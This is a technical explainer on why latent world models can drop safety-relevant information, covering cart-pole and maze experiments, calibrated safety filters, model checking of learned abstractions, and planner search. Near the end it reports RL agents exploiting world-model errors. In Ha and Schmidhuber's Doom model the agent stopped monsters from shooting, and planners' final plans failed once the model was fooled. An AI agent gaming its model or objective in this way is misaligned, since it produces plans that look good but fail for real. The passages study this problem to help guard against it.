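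The proof of the impossibility half starts with any run and creates two companions, one by adding a tiny amount of a hidden growing mode and the other by subtracting the same amount. All three runs have the same latents, so the controller takes the same actions in each. Because h is linear, whatever makes one companion safer makes the other less safe by the same amount, and for a suitable mode that amount grows without limit. A certificate's value would have to stay below the value of h for the less safe companion, but a continuous function of a bounded latent can't fall without limit.

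Unlike Kim and colleagues' mutual information measure, the test accounts for how a missing quantity changes over time. Two encoders might preserve equally little information about safety at one moment. Engineers can allow for the missing quantity with a finite margin if it fades, but not if it grows without limit and never affects the latent.

### Two carts with the same latent history

The cart and pole are a more physical example. In Mootz and colleagues' simulation, the track extends 2 meters on either side of the center, and true safety is h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, but drops the cart's position and speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so dropping them doesn't make the model less accurate.

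The linear theorem does not quite cover the cart's position, because a freely rolling cart neither speeds up nor slows down. But if the pole starts perfectly upright and the cart drifts at 0.1 meters per second, the latent is zero and the controller does nothing. The cart leaves the track after 20 seconds, and its true safety keeps falling after that, so by the definition of a certificate, none exists.

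The researchers then ran two simulations with the pole initially leaning 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. In one, the cart started at rest in the center, and in the other, it started 1.5 meters from the center, moving outward at 0.5 meters per second. The controller balanced the pole identically in both, and the latents and model errors matched throughout. The first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

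For more than seven seconds, one cart is on the track and the other is off it, yet both have the same latent history. An emergency move to the left would help one cart and harm the other. If a monitor always raised an alarm, its alarm would eventually be correct for both runs, because both end badly, but it would not distinguish the carts during those seconds.

### Sixty learned encoders

In those examples, the researchers chose what the encoder dropped. They also trained 60 small encoders to compress the four numbers that describe the cart and pole into two, using 40 eight-second recordings of an expert controller. All 60 learned to predict how the latent moves and to imitate the expert's actions. Half were also trained, with a third loss, to make a weighted sum of the latent's two numbers give the cart's position. One of the 30 encoders trained without that loss drove the cart off the track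 in testing, and the researchers set it aside.

| Measure | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to read out cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Estimated model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Estimated model error, range | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders with a non-vacuous bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

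In these figures, model error doesn't help in choosing an encoder. The encoders that support a certificate have a slightly larger error on average than those that don't. The two groups overlap in model error but not in fiber defect.

The last row compares the barrier's largest possible value with the size of the two margins. The barrier is computed from the estimated position and can't exceed 1. For a typical plain encoder, the margins are 0.80 for the fiber defect and about 0.20 for the model error, which add up to about 1, leaving nothing. For a typical encoder with the position loss, they are about 0.03 and 0.35.

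The result of 29 out of 30 depends on the choice of α, which Mootz and colleagues set to 4. The margin for model error is Lγ/α, so a larger α makes it smaller. With α at 1, 2 and 8, the bound was non-vacuous for 3, 19 and 30 of the 30 encoders with the position loss. For the plain encoders, the count was zero at each of these values, because α doesn't affect the fiber defect. For 14 of the 29, the barrier also violated its rate condition at some of the recorded states, so the transfer bound didn't apply to those encoders.

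The researchers estimated the defect in two ways and kept the larger result. One compared recorded states whose latents were less than 0.05 apart. Among the plain encoders, the worst such pairs matched a cart near the center with a cart about 1.5 meters away. The other started from a recorded state and searched along its fiber for the least safe state. Both estimates can be too high or too low. They can show that an encoder is unpromising, but they don't certify the 29 that passed.

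All 59 remaining encoders kept the cart on the track, with or without a usable bound. The researchers built a barrier for the encoder they had set aside, using the four test runs in which the cart stayed on the track. In the fifth run, the barrier still had a value of 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track.

These experiments differ greatly from controlling a robot with a camera. The encoders received the true state as input, and their training used the state's exact rate of change and an expert with full access to the state. World models trained on images have none of this. The researchers also didn't build a safety filter from any of the 60 encoders.

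The theory also treats the encoder as a fixed, smooth function of the current state. Many world models instead carry memory from one step to the next or use discrete latents, and Mootz and colleagues leave both cases open.

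## A block in a maze that the planner's model does not keep

Engineers can't compute the fiber defect from logs that record only whether an action ended well. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian found a way to compare latents using only such logs. They tried it on a simulated task in which the planner's world model left out an obstacle that was in plain view of the camera.

### A ball and a block

A planner pushes a ball to a goal through a U-shaped maze with seven open squares. At the start of each episode, the simulator puts a solid block in one of these squares at random, where it stays until the episode ends. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity from motion sensors, plus the current and previous camera images, which are the only inputs that show the block.

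An action is five pushes in a row. The filter checks each action before the ball moves, and if the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. The researchers call an action a hazard if it leads to a collision with the block or a wall, either during the five pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. In 3,000 recorded episodes of random pushes, 16.8 percent of the actions were hazards.

A filter can learn where the walls are, because they never move, and predict a collision with them from the ball's position and velocity alone. But the block is in a different square each time, so the filter has to get its location from the images.

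### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three existing designs, which use the safety labels at different points in training.

The simplest design is to train the world model without labels, freeze it, and then train a classifier on its latent. Kim and colleagues built their filters for the wax and the rice this way. In the maze, a filter of this kind reads the *planner latent*, the same 192 numbers the planner uses.

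Engineers can also train the world model itself to predict the labels. SafeDreamer does this with its cost predictor. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a world model on recordings that include failure labels. Mootz and colleagues call the result the *jointly trained latent*.

The remaining design leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate *safety encoder* on the labels. The encoder turns the same inputs into a *safety latent* of 20 numbers, 16 from the images and 4 for the ball's position and velocity.

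In all three cases, the planner searched with the cross-entropy method in the original world model, so only the filter differed.

### Counting the overlap

Latents are continuous, so two logged situations almost never have identical latents, and a contaminated fiber never appears directly in the logs. Mootz and colleagues therefore grouped similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into 9 bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a *cell*. The *overlap* is the share of safe logged actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

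Here is a made-up log of 100 safe actions and 20 hazards, sorted into four cells using two different latents:

| Cell | Latent that omits the block: safe / hazards | Latent that keeps the block: safe / hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| 2 | 30 / 2 | 35 / 0 |
| 3 | 40 / 8 | 10 / 6 |
| 4 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 14 |

With the latent that omits the block, cells 2, 3 and 4 contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 40 + 10) / 100 = 0.80. With the other latent it is (10 + 5) / 100 = 0.15.

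The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard. Such a filter has to refuse every cell that contains a logged hazard, including all the safe actions in it. The overlap is the share of safe actions in those cells, so the filter can't refuse a smaller share. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum.

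A cell with one hazard counts the same in the overlap as a cell with ten. In the left-hand column, a filter that accepted cell 2 would miss 2 of the 20 hazards but refuse 50 safe actions instead of 80. A filter that is allowed to miss a few hazards can therefore refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. If everything falls into one cell, it is 1, and if every action has its own cell, it is 0. Comparisons therefore make sense only between latents divided equally finely. Mootz and colleagues tried three numbers of clusters, with three random clusterings for each:

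| Latent | 50 clusters | 100 clusters | 200 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 0.97–1.00 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Jointly trained latent | 1.00 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.78–0.81 |
| Safety latent | 0.52–0.54 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.37 |

With 100 clusters, the 96,000 logged actions filled 900 cells, or about 107 per cell. Cells this large help explain the overlap values near 1, because a single hazardous action could make a hundred safe actions in its cell count as overlapping. But the safety latent has a much lower overlap at every cell size, so its advantage doesn't depend on one choice of size.

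### The same scene with the block moved

A high overlap shows that safe and dangerous situations are mixed together, but not which information is missing. To test whether the block's position was missing, Mootz and colleagues built 600 *scene pairs*. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action. Only the block's square differs, and the action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other.

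| Latent | Pairs in which both scenes share a cell | Pairs in which the filter refuses only the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 100% | 0% |
| Jointly trained latent | 98% | 10% |
| Safety latent | 9% | 86% |

The filter on the planner latent rejected both scenes in 484 pairs and accepted both in the other 116. Moving the block changed the planner latent by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between scenes from different pairs, so this filter is useless as a check for the block.

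The result casts doubt on the idea that reconstructing actions protects whatever matters for control. The planner's model had been trained with the action reconstruction that Toso and colleagues introduced to preserve instabilities. Their theorem covers only what the actions can move, so it does not cover the block, which no push moves. But other researchers expected more from this kind of training. The method in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) was meant to recover everything that affects an agent's control, such as "an obstacle blocking the robot arm's motion". The block stops the ball, so knowing its location should help to reconstruct pushes that ended against it.

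The random pushes in the training data may be part of the explanation. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained encoders on small images with a patch in one corner. The patch determined which action would earn a reward, but the agent couldn't change it. When the actions in the data were random, an encoder trained to reconstruct those actions lost the patch, so a linear readout identified it only 52 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. When the actions depended on the patch, the same training could preserve it.

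Random pushes likewise give no information about the block until the ball hits it. Recordings of a driver who steers around the block might lead the encoder to keep it, though Mootz and colleagues didn't test this. The comparison is also imperfect because Pendharkar's patch changed at random from one step to the next, making it effectively noise for a model trained on prediction, whereas the block stays put for a whole episode and should be easy to predict.

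### A 2 percent guarantee that misses 15 percent of one hazard

A filter with one decision per cell is too crude to use on a robot. To build the actual filters, Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to accept at most 2 percent of hazards. They took one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the threshold at the 11th lowest danger score among these.

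| Filter reads | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained latent | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Safety latent | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters met the target to within sampling error. But the filter on the planner latent accepted 15.3 percent of the block hazards, which are actions that are unsafe only because of the block.

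Both numbers can be true because walls caused most of the hazards. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hazards involve only walls and 100 involve the block. If the filter accepts 3 of the wall hazards and 15 of the block hazards, it accepts 18 in total, or 1.8 percent. The guarantee holds even though the filter misses about one in seven block collisions. In a room with more blocks and fewer walls, the overall miss rate would rise toward 15 percent. The guarantee wouldn't cover that room, because it depends on new hazards resembling those used for calibration.

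*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* warns that, in general, an average guarantee can hold while one group of cases does systematically worse than another. The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) calls Mondrian conformal prediction. In the maze, engineers could compute one threshold from wall hazards and another from block hazards. Because the type of hazard isn't known in advance, the filter would have to use the stricter threshold.

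This remedy needs at least 49 examples of block hazards for a 2 percent level, and the threshold is unreliable when a group has few examples. Someone also has to identify blocks as a separate group beforehand. Calibration also can't restore the missing block to the latent. The filter on the planner latent gives both scenes of a pair practically the same score, so it can catch more block hazards only by refusing more safe actions.

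A better latent matters most when few misses are acceptable. At an acceptable miss rate of 0.2 percent, the filter on the planner latent rejected 67 percent of safe actions, compared with 28 percent for the filter on the safety latent. At 20 percent, all three filters rejected about 4 percent of safe actions.

These refusal rates depend on the classifiers as well as on what the latents contain. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same classifier the full true state, which contains all the relevant information, including the block's position, it refused 25.9 percent of safe actions at the 2 percent level, more than with the safety latent. The safety encoder had apparently arranged the information so that it was easier to learn from.

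### Running the planner

The researchers then ran the planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. An episode ended when the ball reached the goal or hit something, or after 60 actions. In 109 episodes, the start and the goal were on the same side of the block, so the goal was reachable. The first two columns of results show percentages of those 109 episodes, and the collision figures are percentages of all 150.

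| Filter reads | Goals reached | Ran out of actions | Wall collisions | Block collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the filter on the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and collisions fell from 48 to 7 percent of episodes. The other two latent filters made the ball brake so often that it usually did not reach the goal.

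The filter on the safety latent had the most collisions of the three, however. Part of the difference is that a ball that keeps braking rarely hits anything. But with the true-state filter, the planner reached slightly more goals with half as many wall collisions, so movement alone doesn't explain the safety latent's extra collisions. The gap is a handful of episodes.

The calibration used random actions, so its 2 percent bound doesn't strictly cover actions that a planner chooses. In these runs, the filter on the safety latent also used a different classifier, the one trained together with its encoder. That classifier refused 19.4 percent of safe actions on the logged data, compared with 16.1 percent for the other classifier.

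### Why joint training helped so little

Adding labels to the world model's training worked less well than expected. The labels gave the encoder a signal about collisions with the block, and moving the block changed the jointly trained latent roughly 900 times as much as the planner latent, relative to the typical distance between scenes. But that change was still only about 1 percent of the typical distance.

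Labels can work much better than this. When Pendharkar added reward prediction to the training, a linear readout identified the patch every time, and it was right 77 percent of the time when only 2 percent of the recorded steps had rewards. But every reward depended on the patch, whereas only a minority of the labels in the maze depend on the block. A label predictor can get most labels right from the ball's position and velocity, so representing the block reduces the label loss only slightly, and the model is also trained on losses for prediction and action reconstruction. Mootz and colleagues gave the label loss a weight of one. A larger weight, or recordings with more block collisions, might have changed the result.

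The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of where the labels enter, because the safety encoder differs from the other two in other ways. It is a different kind of network, has a much smaller latent, and learned to predict a braking time as well as the label. The researchers trained it three times with different random seeds, but trained each of the others only once. They also trained everything on an earlier version of the labels that missed collisions during the pushes, and used corrected labels only for testing.

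So the results are good evidence that this safety encoder beat these two alternatives in one maze with one world model, but weak evidence against joint training in general. Huang and colleagues also trained SafeDreamer's latent to reconstruct the image, and in Pendharkar's experiments reconstruction alone preserved the patch perfectly, along with every irrelevant feature. Joint training may therefore do better in a model that is also trained to reconstruct the image.

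### Retraining a vision network for safety

Instead of being trained from scratch, a safety encoder can start as a network that has already learned to process images. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leaving such networks frozen with *fine-tuning* them, which means continuing to train them along with the filter. Fine-tuning increased safety violations in only 2 of 18 comparisons. In a simulated task where a car avoids two obstacles, fine-tuning one version of DINOv2 reduced the average from 4.96 violations per episode to 0.60.

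Fine-tuning made most of the filters too cautious in a harder navigation task. With the same version of DINOv2, the share of episodes that reached the goal fell from 44 to 26 percent. Fine-tuning also made the existing latent dynamics useless, because they had learned to predict the old latents. A separate safety encoder avoids the second problem, since the planner keeps its own encoder and dynamics.

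The study also found that planning and safety checking can work best with different networks. For a humanoid robot placing an apple in a bowl, a filter built on the frozen network R3M averaged 1.88 violations when it evaluated the current latent and action directly, and 8.14 when it evaluated the next latent predicted by the world model. R3M's latents contained the information the filter needed to detect danger, but the world model predicted them poorly.

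*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate safety network to inform the agent instead of overruling it. The network estimates how many steps remain before the agent enters an unsafe state, and the agent receives this estimate as an extra input. The motivating example is an agent that must cross an island without stepping into water. With only a penalty to learn from, the agent came to treat nearly every square as bad and shuffled between two or three squares near the start. When the researchers also told it the distance to the nearest water, it learned to reach the goal.

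### Naming a hazard with a picture

Like the filter on the planner latent, *AnySafe* keeps the world model frozen, but it adds a small trained network called a projector. The user supplies a picture of the outcome to avoid. The projector transforms the latents of that picture and of the current scene, and the filter treats the scene as a failure if the similarity between the two results exceeds a calibrated threshold.

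In a test with a simulated car, the filter's average accuracy across safe and unsafe states was 94 percent with the projector and 76 percent without it. The world model's latent already contained the car's position, but similar latents didn't reliably mean similar danger, and the projector corrected that. The projector would help much less in the maze, where the latent barely changes when the block moves.

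The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table, and compared it with three filters, each trained to protect one fixed region. Given a picture of objects lying between two of those regions, *AnySafe* identified the new region as off limits, and none of the fixed filters did. However, the method assumes that the picture resembles something in the world model's training data, and the projector needs detailed labels, in this case the positions of the objects in 300 recordings.

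The projector can lose information too. When the filter for the simulated car received only the projector's output instead of the full latent, the share of starting points from which its fallback policy kept the car safe fell from 92 percent to 50 percent. The projector had learned to compare positions and had dropped the car's heading, which the filter needs to predict where the car will go next. The safety encoder in the maze could lose information in a similar way, because it learned only from collision labels.

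## Model checking a learned abstraction

*Model checking* works in advance and covers every path a system can take, whereas the filters in the maze checked one action at a time while the ball was moving. It needs a finite model consisting of a list of states, the possible transitions between them, and labels such as "unsafe" on some states. To check the property "an unsafe state is never reached", the model checker starts from the initial states, adds every state that can follow, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If none of these states is labeled unsafe, the property holds. Otherwise, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a path that leads to an unsafe state.

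A robot's surroundings don't form a finite set of states, so some researchers check a learned latent model instead. The result is exact for the model, but what it implies for the robot depends on which states the encoder merged. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that most methods in the field check an abstraction of the agent and its environment, so people need to know what the abstraction leaves out to interpret the guarantee.

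### Properties that hold trivially

Most model checkers return a counterexample when a property fails but no evidence when it passes. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) describes a growing awareness that a pass can hide an error in the system or the property. For example, the property "every request is eventually granted" holds in a system that never sends a request. Such a pass is called *vacuous*.

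Beer and colleagues had already found an efficient test for a restricted set of properties, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to a more expressive language. The test replaces part of the property with something impossible and runs the checker again. Suppose engineers check that the delivery robot slows down whenever it crosses a wet tile, and the property holds. They then replace "slows down" with something the robot can never do. If the property still holds, the robot never crosses a wet tile in the model, so the first result was vacuous. They would find this with the encoder that kept only the robot's position.

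This test can miss a meaningless pass for the simpler property "no glass ever breaks". Replacing "a glass breaks" with something that is always true gives a property that fails in every model, so the test classifies the original pass as meaningful. But the original property also holds if no state in the model has the label "broken". Engineers therefore have to check separately that the label appears and that the encoder assigns it to the right situations.

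### Copying the labels into the latent

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, build the labels into the encoder. They start with a policy that a neural network has learned by trial and error in a simulator, and train four things together:

- an encoder that turns the true state into a string of bits (9 bits in one task, which allows 512 latent states)
- latent dynamics that give a probability for each possible next string
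- a latent policy that chooses actions from the bits
- a decoder that reconstructs the true state and action.

Training reduces the reconstruction error, along with the reward and transition losses used in DeepMDP. Another loss term penalizes differences between the transitions the original policy makes in the simulator and those the latent policy makes in the model, which makes the latent policy a close copy of the original. The guarantees apply only to the latent policy, so the robot has to run that policy instead of the original.

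The encoder copies each state's labels into the first bits of its latent. With 9 bits and two labels, "goal" and "unsafe", training determines only the last seven bits. A state that is unsafe now can therefore never share a latent with one that is safe now.

Delgrange and colleagues make the prediction for each label bit depend on the bits before it, which avoids predicting impossible combinations. If half of all transitions lead to the goal and half to an unsafe state, a model that predicts each bit separately would give a 25 percent chance to a state that is both goal and unsafe, even though no such state exists.

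Copying the labels requires a source for them both in training and while the robot is running. A simulator can supply them, but a robot with only a color camera can't detect whether the wax is too hot. Copying also doesn't separate two states that are safe now but have different futures. For example, a wet tile and a dry tile have the same labels until a glass breaks.

It does make such a merger increase the model error, much as predicting a safety cost did, because the model can't predict which crossings will break a glass.

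### What the bound covers

Let p(s) be the probability of failure from the true state s, discounted so that a failure after t steps counts γᵗ. Let p̄ be the same quantity computed in the latent model, φ the encoder, and L_P the transition loss. For a safety property, where reward plays no part, the bisimulation bound becomes

average of | p(s) − p̄(φ(s)) | ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ)

Both the average and the loss are taken over the states the latent policy visits in the long run in the real environment. The bound therefore gives little assurance about states the policy rarely visits, and none about a different planner that goes elsewhere. Another version covers two particular states with the same latent, but like DeepMDP's, it divides by how often the policy visits each of them.

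Nobody can compute L_P exactly, so the researchers estimate it from recorded steps. The estimate is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that, with a chosen probability, the true loss exceeds it by no more than a small margin. About 15,000 steps are enough for 95 percent confidence and a margin of 0.01. This confidence applies to the loss estimate and doesn't mean that the robot is safe in 95 percent of runs.

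Delgrange and colleagues applied the method to five standard simulated tasks, with γ = 0.99. Failure meant an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching and staying in a safe region in Pendulum. The last column comes from putting their losses into the formula above.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss | Discounted failure probability in the model | Bound on its average error |
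|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or more carries no information. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005, which is 260 times smaller than the best one in the table. Much of the bound's size comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which reflects errors accumulating over roughly 100 steps. With γ = 0.9, the bound for LunarLander would still be 1.18, and failures more than a few dozen steps away would hardly count.

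The models may be much more accurate than the bound suggests. The latent policies earned about as much reward in the simulator as the original policies, and sometimes more, which would be unlikely if the latent states had lost information that mattered for the task. But this evidence comes from test runs, which engineers could have done without a model checker.

Discounting also makes the failure figures hard to interpret. A guaranteed failure at step 200 counts as only 0.13, so the 0.032 for CartPole could mean a 3 percent chance of failing almost immediately or a 24 percent chance of failing at step 200.

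### Reusing policies from room to room

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to large environments made of connected rooms. In the test, an agent crosses a grid of rooms while adversaries chase it and take its lives. An ordinary learning agent didn't learn to reach the target, even with extra rewards for getting closer. The researchers instead trained four latent policies, one for leaving a room in each direction, and learned each policy together with its latent model rather than copying it afterwards. A planner then chooses a route by multiplying the success values of successive rooms. Because the rooms are alike, a building of nine rooms needs four policies instead of 36.

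The theory assumes that the encoder captures the target and bad states perfectly. It must also account for a change in starting positions. In training, the agent enters a room at a uniformly chosen entrance, but in the building, its entrance and the adversaries' positions depend on the planner and the previous room. In the worst case, the loss measured in training is unrelated to the loss in the building.

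The researchers prove that if training covers the situations that arise in the building, the loss in the building is at most a constant κ times the average training loss, divided by the chance of staying in a room for another step, plus an error for predicting the entrances. If training covers exactly the right entrances, κ can be the largest ratio between an entrance's frequencies in training and in use, raised to the power of the number of states. If one entrance is twice as common in use as in training and the room has 100 states, κ is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

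The measured losses were between 0.48 and 0.78. Even without κ, they give bounds of 48 to 77 on a difference between probabilities. The comparison with actual runs is more informative:

| Rooms | Lives | Runs that reached the target | Discounted success, model | Discounted success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
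| 5 × 5 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones, but the predictions were too high in every row, by a factor of about 2 in the first and 43 in the second. Part of the error may come from how long the agent takes to reach the target rather than from the danger it faces. In the second row, the agent reached the target in 70 percent of runs, and a discounted value of 0.010 would fit successes that take about 420 steps. A single discounted value isn't enough to tell whether the model underestimated the adversaries or the length of the journey.

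Later work continues in this direction. *Deep SPI* (2025) uses world models for safe policy improvement, where "safe" conventionally means that a new policy earns no less reward than the old one. Such a policy could still break the glasses if the reward omits them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) covers environments that change, where a loss measured earlier may no longer apply.

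### A rare transition in a four-state model

Even a very small average loss doesn't justify claiming that something never happens. In this example, the delivery robot's model has four states: kitchen, tile, dining room and broken. The robot always takes the short route, and each delivery takes three steps, including the reset to the kitchen. This time the tile is wet in only 1 of 1,000 deliveries, but a glass breaks whenever the tile is wet. The encoder copies the label "broken" but maps wet and dry tiles to the same state.

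If the engineers record 500 deliveries, there is a 61 percent chance that none involves a wet tile. A model trained on recordings without one may learn that the tile always leads to the dining room. A *sound* model instead includes every transition that nobody has ruled out.

| | Reality | Model fitted to the average | Sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen to tile | always | always | possible |
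| Tile to dining room | 99.9% | always | possible |
| Tile to broken | 0.1% | never | possible |
| "Broken is never reached" from the kitchen | false | holds | not certified |

The fitted model is wrong in one step out of 3,000, so its transition loss is about 0.00033. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the average error in failure probability is 0.033, far tighter than any in the experiments. The bound is correct because the true failure probability is tiny. But the model checker reports that the glass cannot break, even though it is certain to break on a wet day. For the wet tile alone, the bound is 3,000 times larger, or about 99.

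The sound model always includes the transition to broken glass. With that transition included, the checker can certify only the dining room, where the delivery is already over, even though 999 out of 1,000 deliveries succeed. More data wouldn't remove the transition, because it can really happen. Engineers would have to split the tile into a wet state and a dry state and have the robot take the long route when the tile is wet. The checker could then certify the kitchen.

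### Keeping every possible next latent

*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, by Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), builds sound models of this kind for systems whose equations are unknown. Its starting point is that a latent may not have a single successor. Consider a state with two numbers and the rules

x_next = x + y

y_next = 0.1x − y

If the encoder keeps only the sum z = x + y, the next latent is 1.1x. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the latent 1, but the next latent is 1.1 for the first and 0 for the second. No single prediction is right for both, so Reed and colleagues predict the set of latents that can follow from any state with the current latent.

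They restrict the encoder to keep these sets manageable. An ordinary network can fold two distant regions of the state space onto one latent. Theirs has to be a convex function of its input, with further conditions on its layers that keep every fiber in one piece. If the real system moves continuously, the set of next latents is then in one piece too, and a range can enclose it without taking in large gaps. The verification has four steps:

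1. Divide the latent space into cells.
2. Mark a cell unsafe if any unsafe state might map to it, and mark it as a goal only if nothing but goal states can. The researchers find the unsafe cells by encoding sample points from each unsafe region, drawing a convex outline around the results and enlarging it.
3. Include a transition between two cells unless the error bounds on the learned dynamics rule it out.
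4. Give a cell the verdict "yes" if every path from it reaches the goal without entering an unsafe cell, "no" if no path does, and "undecided" otherwise.

They prove that every true state in a "yes" cell reaches the goal safely, with at least 99.99 percent confidence in their experiments. That figure accounts for the risk that the sample points missed part of a region.

The proof has other conditions that the figure doesn't cover. The system must be deterministic, and the encoder must receive the full state. The engineers must know how fast the system can change and which states it can reach, and the learned dynamics must accurately capture the variation within each fiber. If these conditions hold, a "yes" means the system is safe, because the check already accounts for the merged states.

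### What soundness costs

The researchers compressed each of their test systems to two numbers:

| System | Share of the latent space with a "yes" | Time to build the finite model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers, no obstacle | 100% | 8 minutes |
| 6 numbers, no obstacle | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 numbers, one obstacle | 47% | 70 minutes |
| Robot with 24 range readings and a position | 48% | 104 minutes |

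In the case with 6 numbers and one obstacle, about 60 percent of the runs that started in "no" cells avoided the obstacle and reached the goal. The method had enlarged the obstacle in the latent space, so safe routes appeared to pass through it. Only the "yes" verdicts come with a guarantee, and a robot that treated every cell without a "yes" as forbidden would rule out many safe starting points.

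For the robot with range readings, Reed and colleagues show a safe run and an unsafe run that begin in the same cell near an obstacle, so a sound method can't give that cell a "yes". Smaller cells could separate the two starting points only if their latents differ. The range readings also jump at the edges of obstacles, which makes the system discontinuous. The method encloses each jump in a connected set, and they attribute some of the undecided area to these enclosures.

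Compression can still make verification easier. When the original six-dimensional state space was divided into cells instead of the two-dimensional latent space, the only states verified to reach the goal after 51 minutes of computation were those already in it. Some state variables changed so slowly that the system appeared able to loop within one cell forever. The latent space mixed slow and fast variables, which removed many of these apparent loops.

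But a latent of two numbers is very small, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the latent. Splitting each of two numbers into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells. Splitting each of LeWorldModel's 192 numbers into only high and low would give 2¹⁹² cells, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

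## Planners that search longer and fail more often

Unlike a model checker, a planner examines only a sample of the possible futures. Searching longer usually finds better plans at first, but it also leaves more room for model exploitation, in which a plan scores well only because the model is wrong about it. An error that rarely shows up in tests can then determine most of the planner's choices.

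### A game in which the monsters stop shooting

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside a latent world model of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that worked in the model but not in the real game. In some runs, its movements kept the monsters from shooting at all, and if a fireball began to form, they could make it disappear.

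A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent with a nearly perfect score in the model did no better in the real game than random actions, which scored 210. More randomness in the model made it harder to exploit, but too much made it too difficult to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and says that such an agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

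According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), control researchers wrote about this problem, the exploitation of uncertain models, as early as 1996, but the term "model exploitation" became established only after Ha and Schmidhuber's work.

### Success that peaks after eleven rounds

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit current latent world models. They ran the cross-entropy method for its usual 30 rounds and executed the current plan in the simulator after every round, always from the same starting point. Most benchmarks report only whether an agent eventually succeeds with replanning, so they don't show what happens during a single search.

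One of their tasks, Wall, requires an agent to pass through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM as the world model, planning solved 56 percent of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, computed by encoding the image the agent actually reached, began to rise after round 11.

The planner found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point in its search, but its final plan failed on 64 of these. Tian and colleagues call this share, 52 percent, the *adversarial rate*, after adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized until a classifier confidently mislabels them. Wherever they could compare the two plans, the failing one had a lower predicted cost than the working one it replaced.

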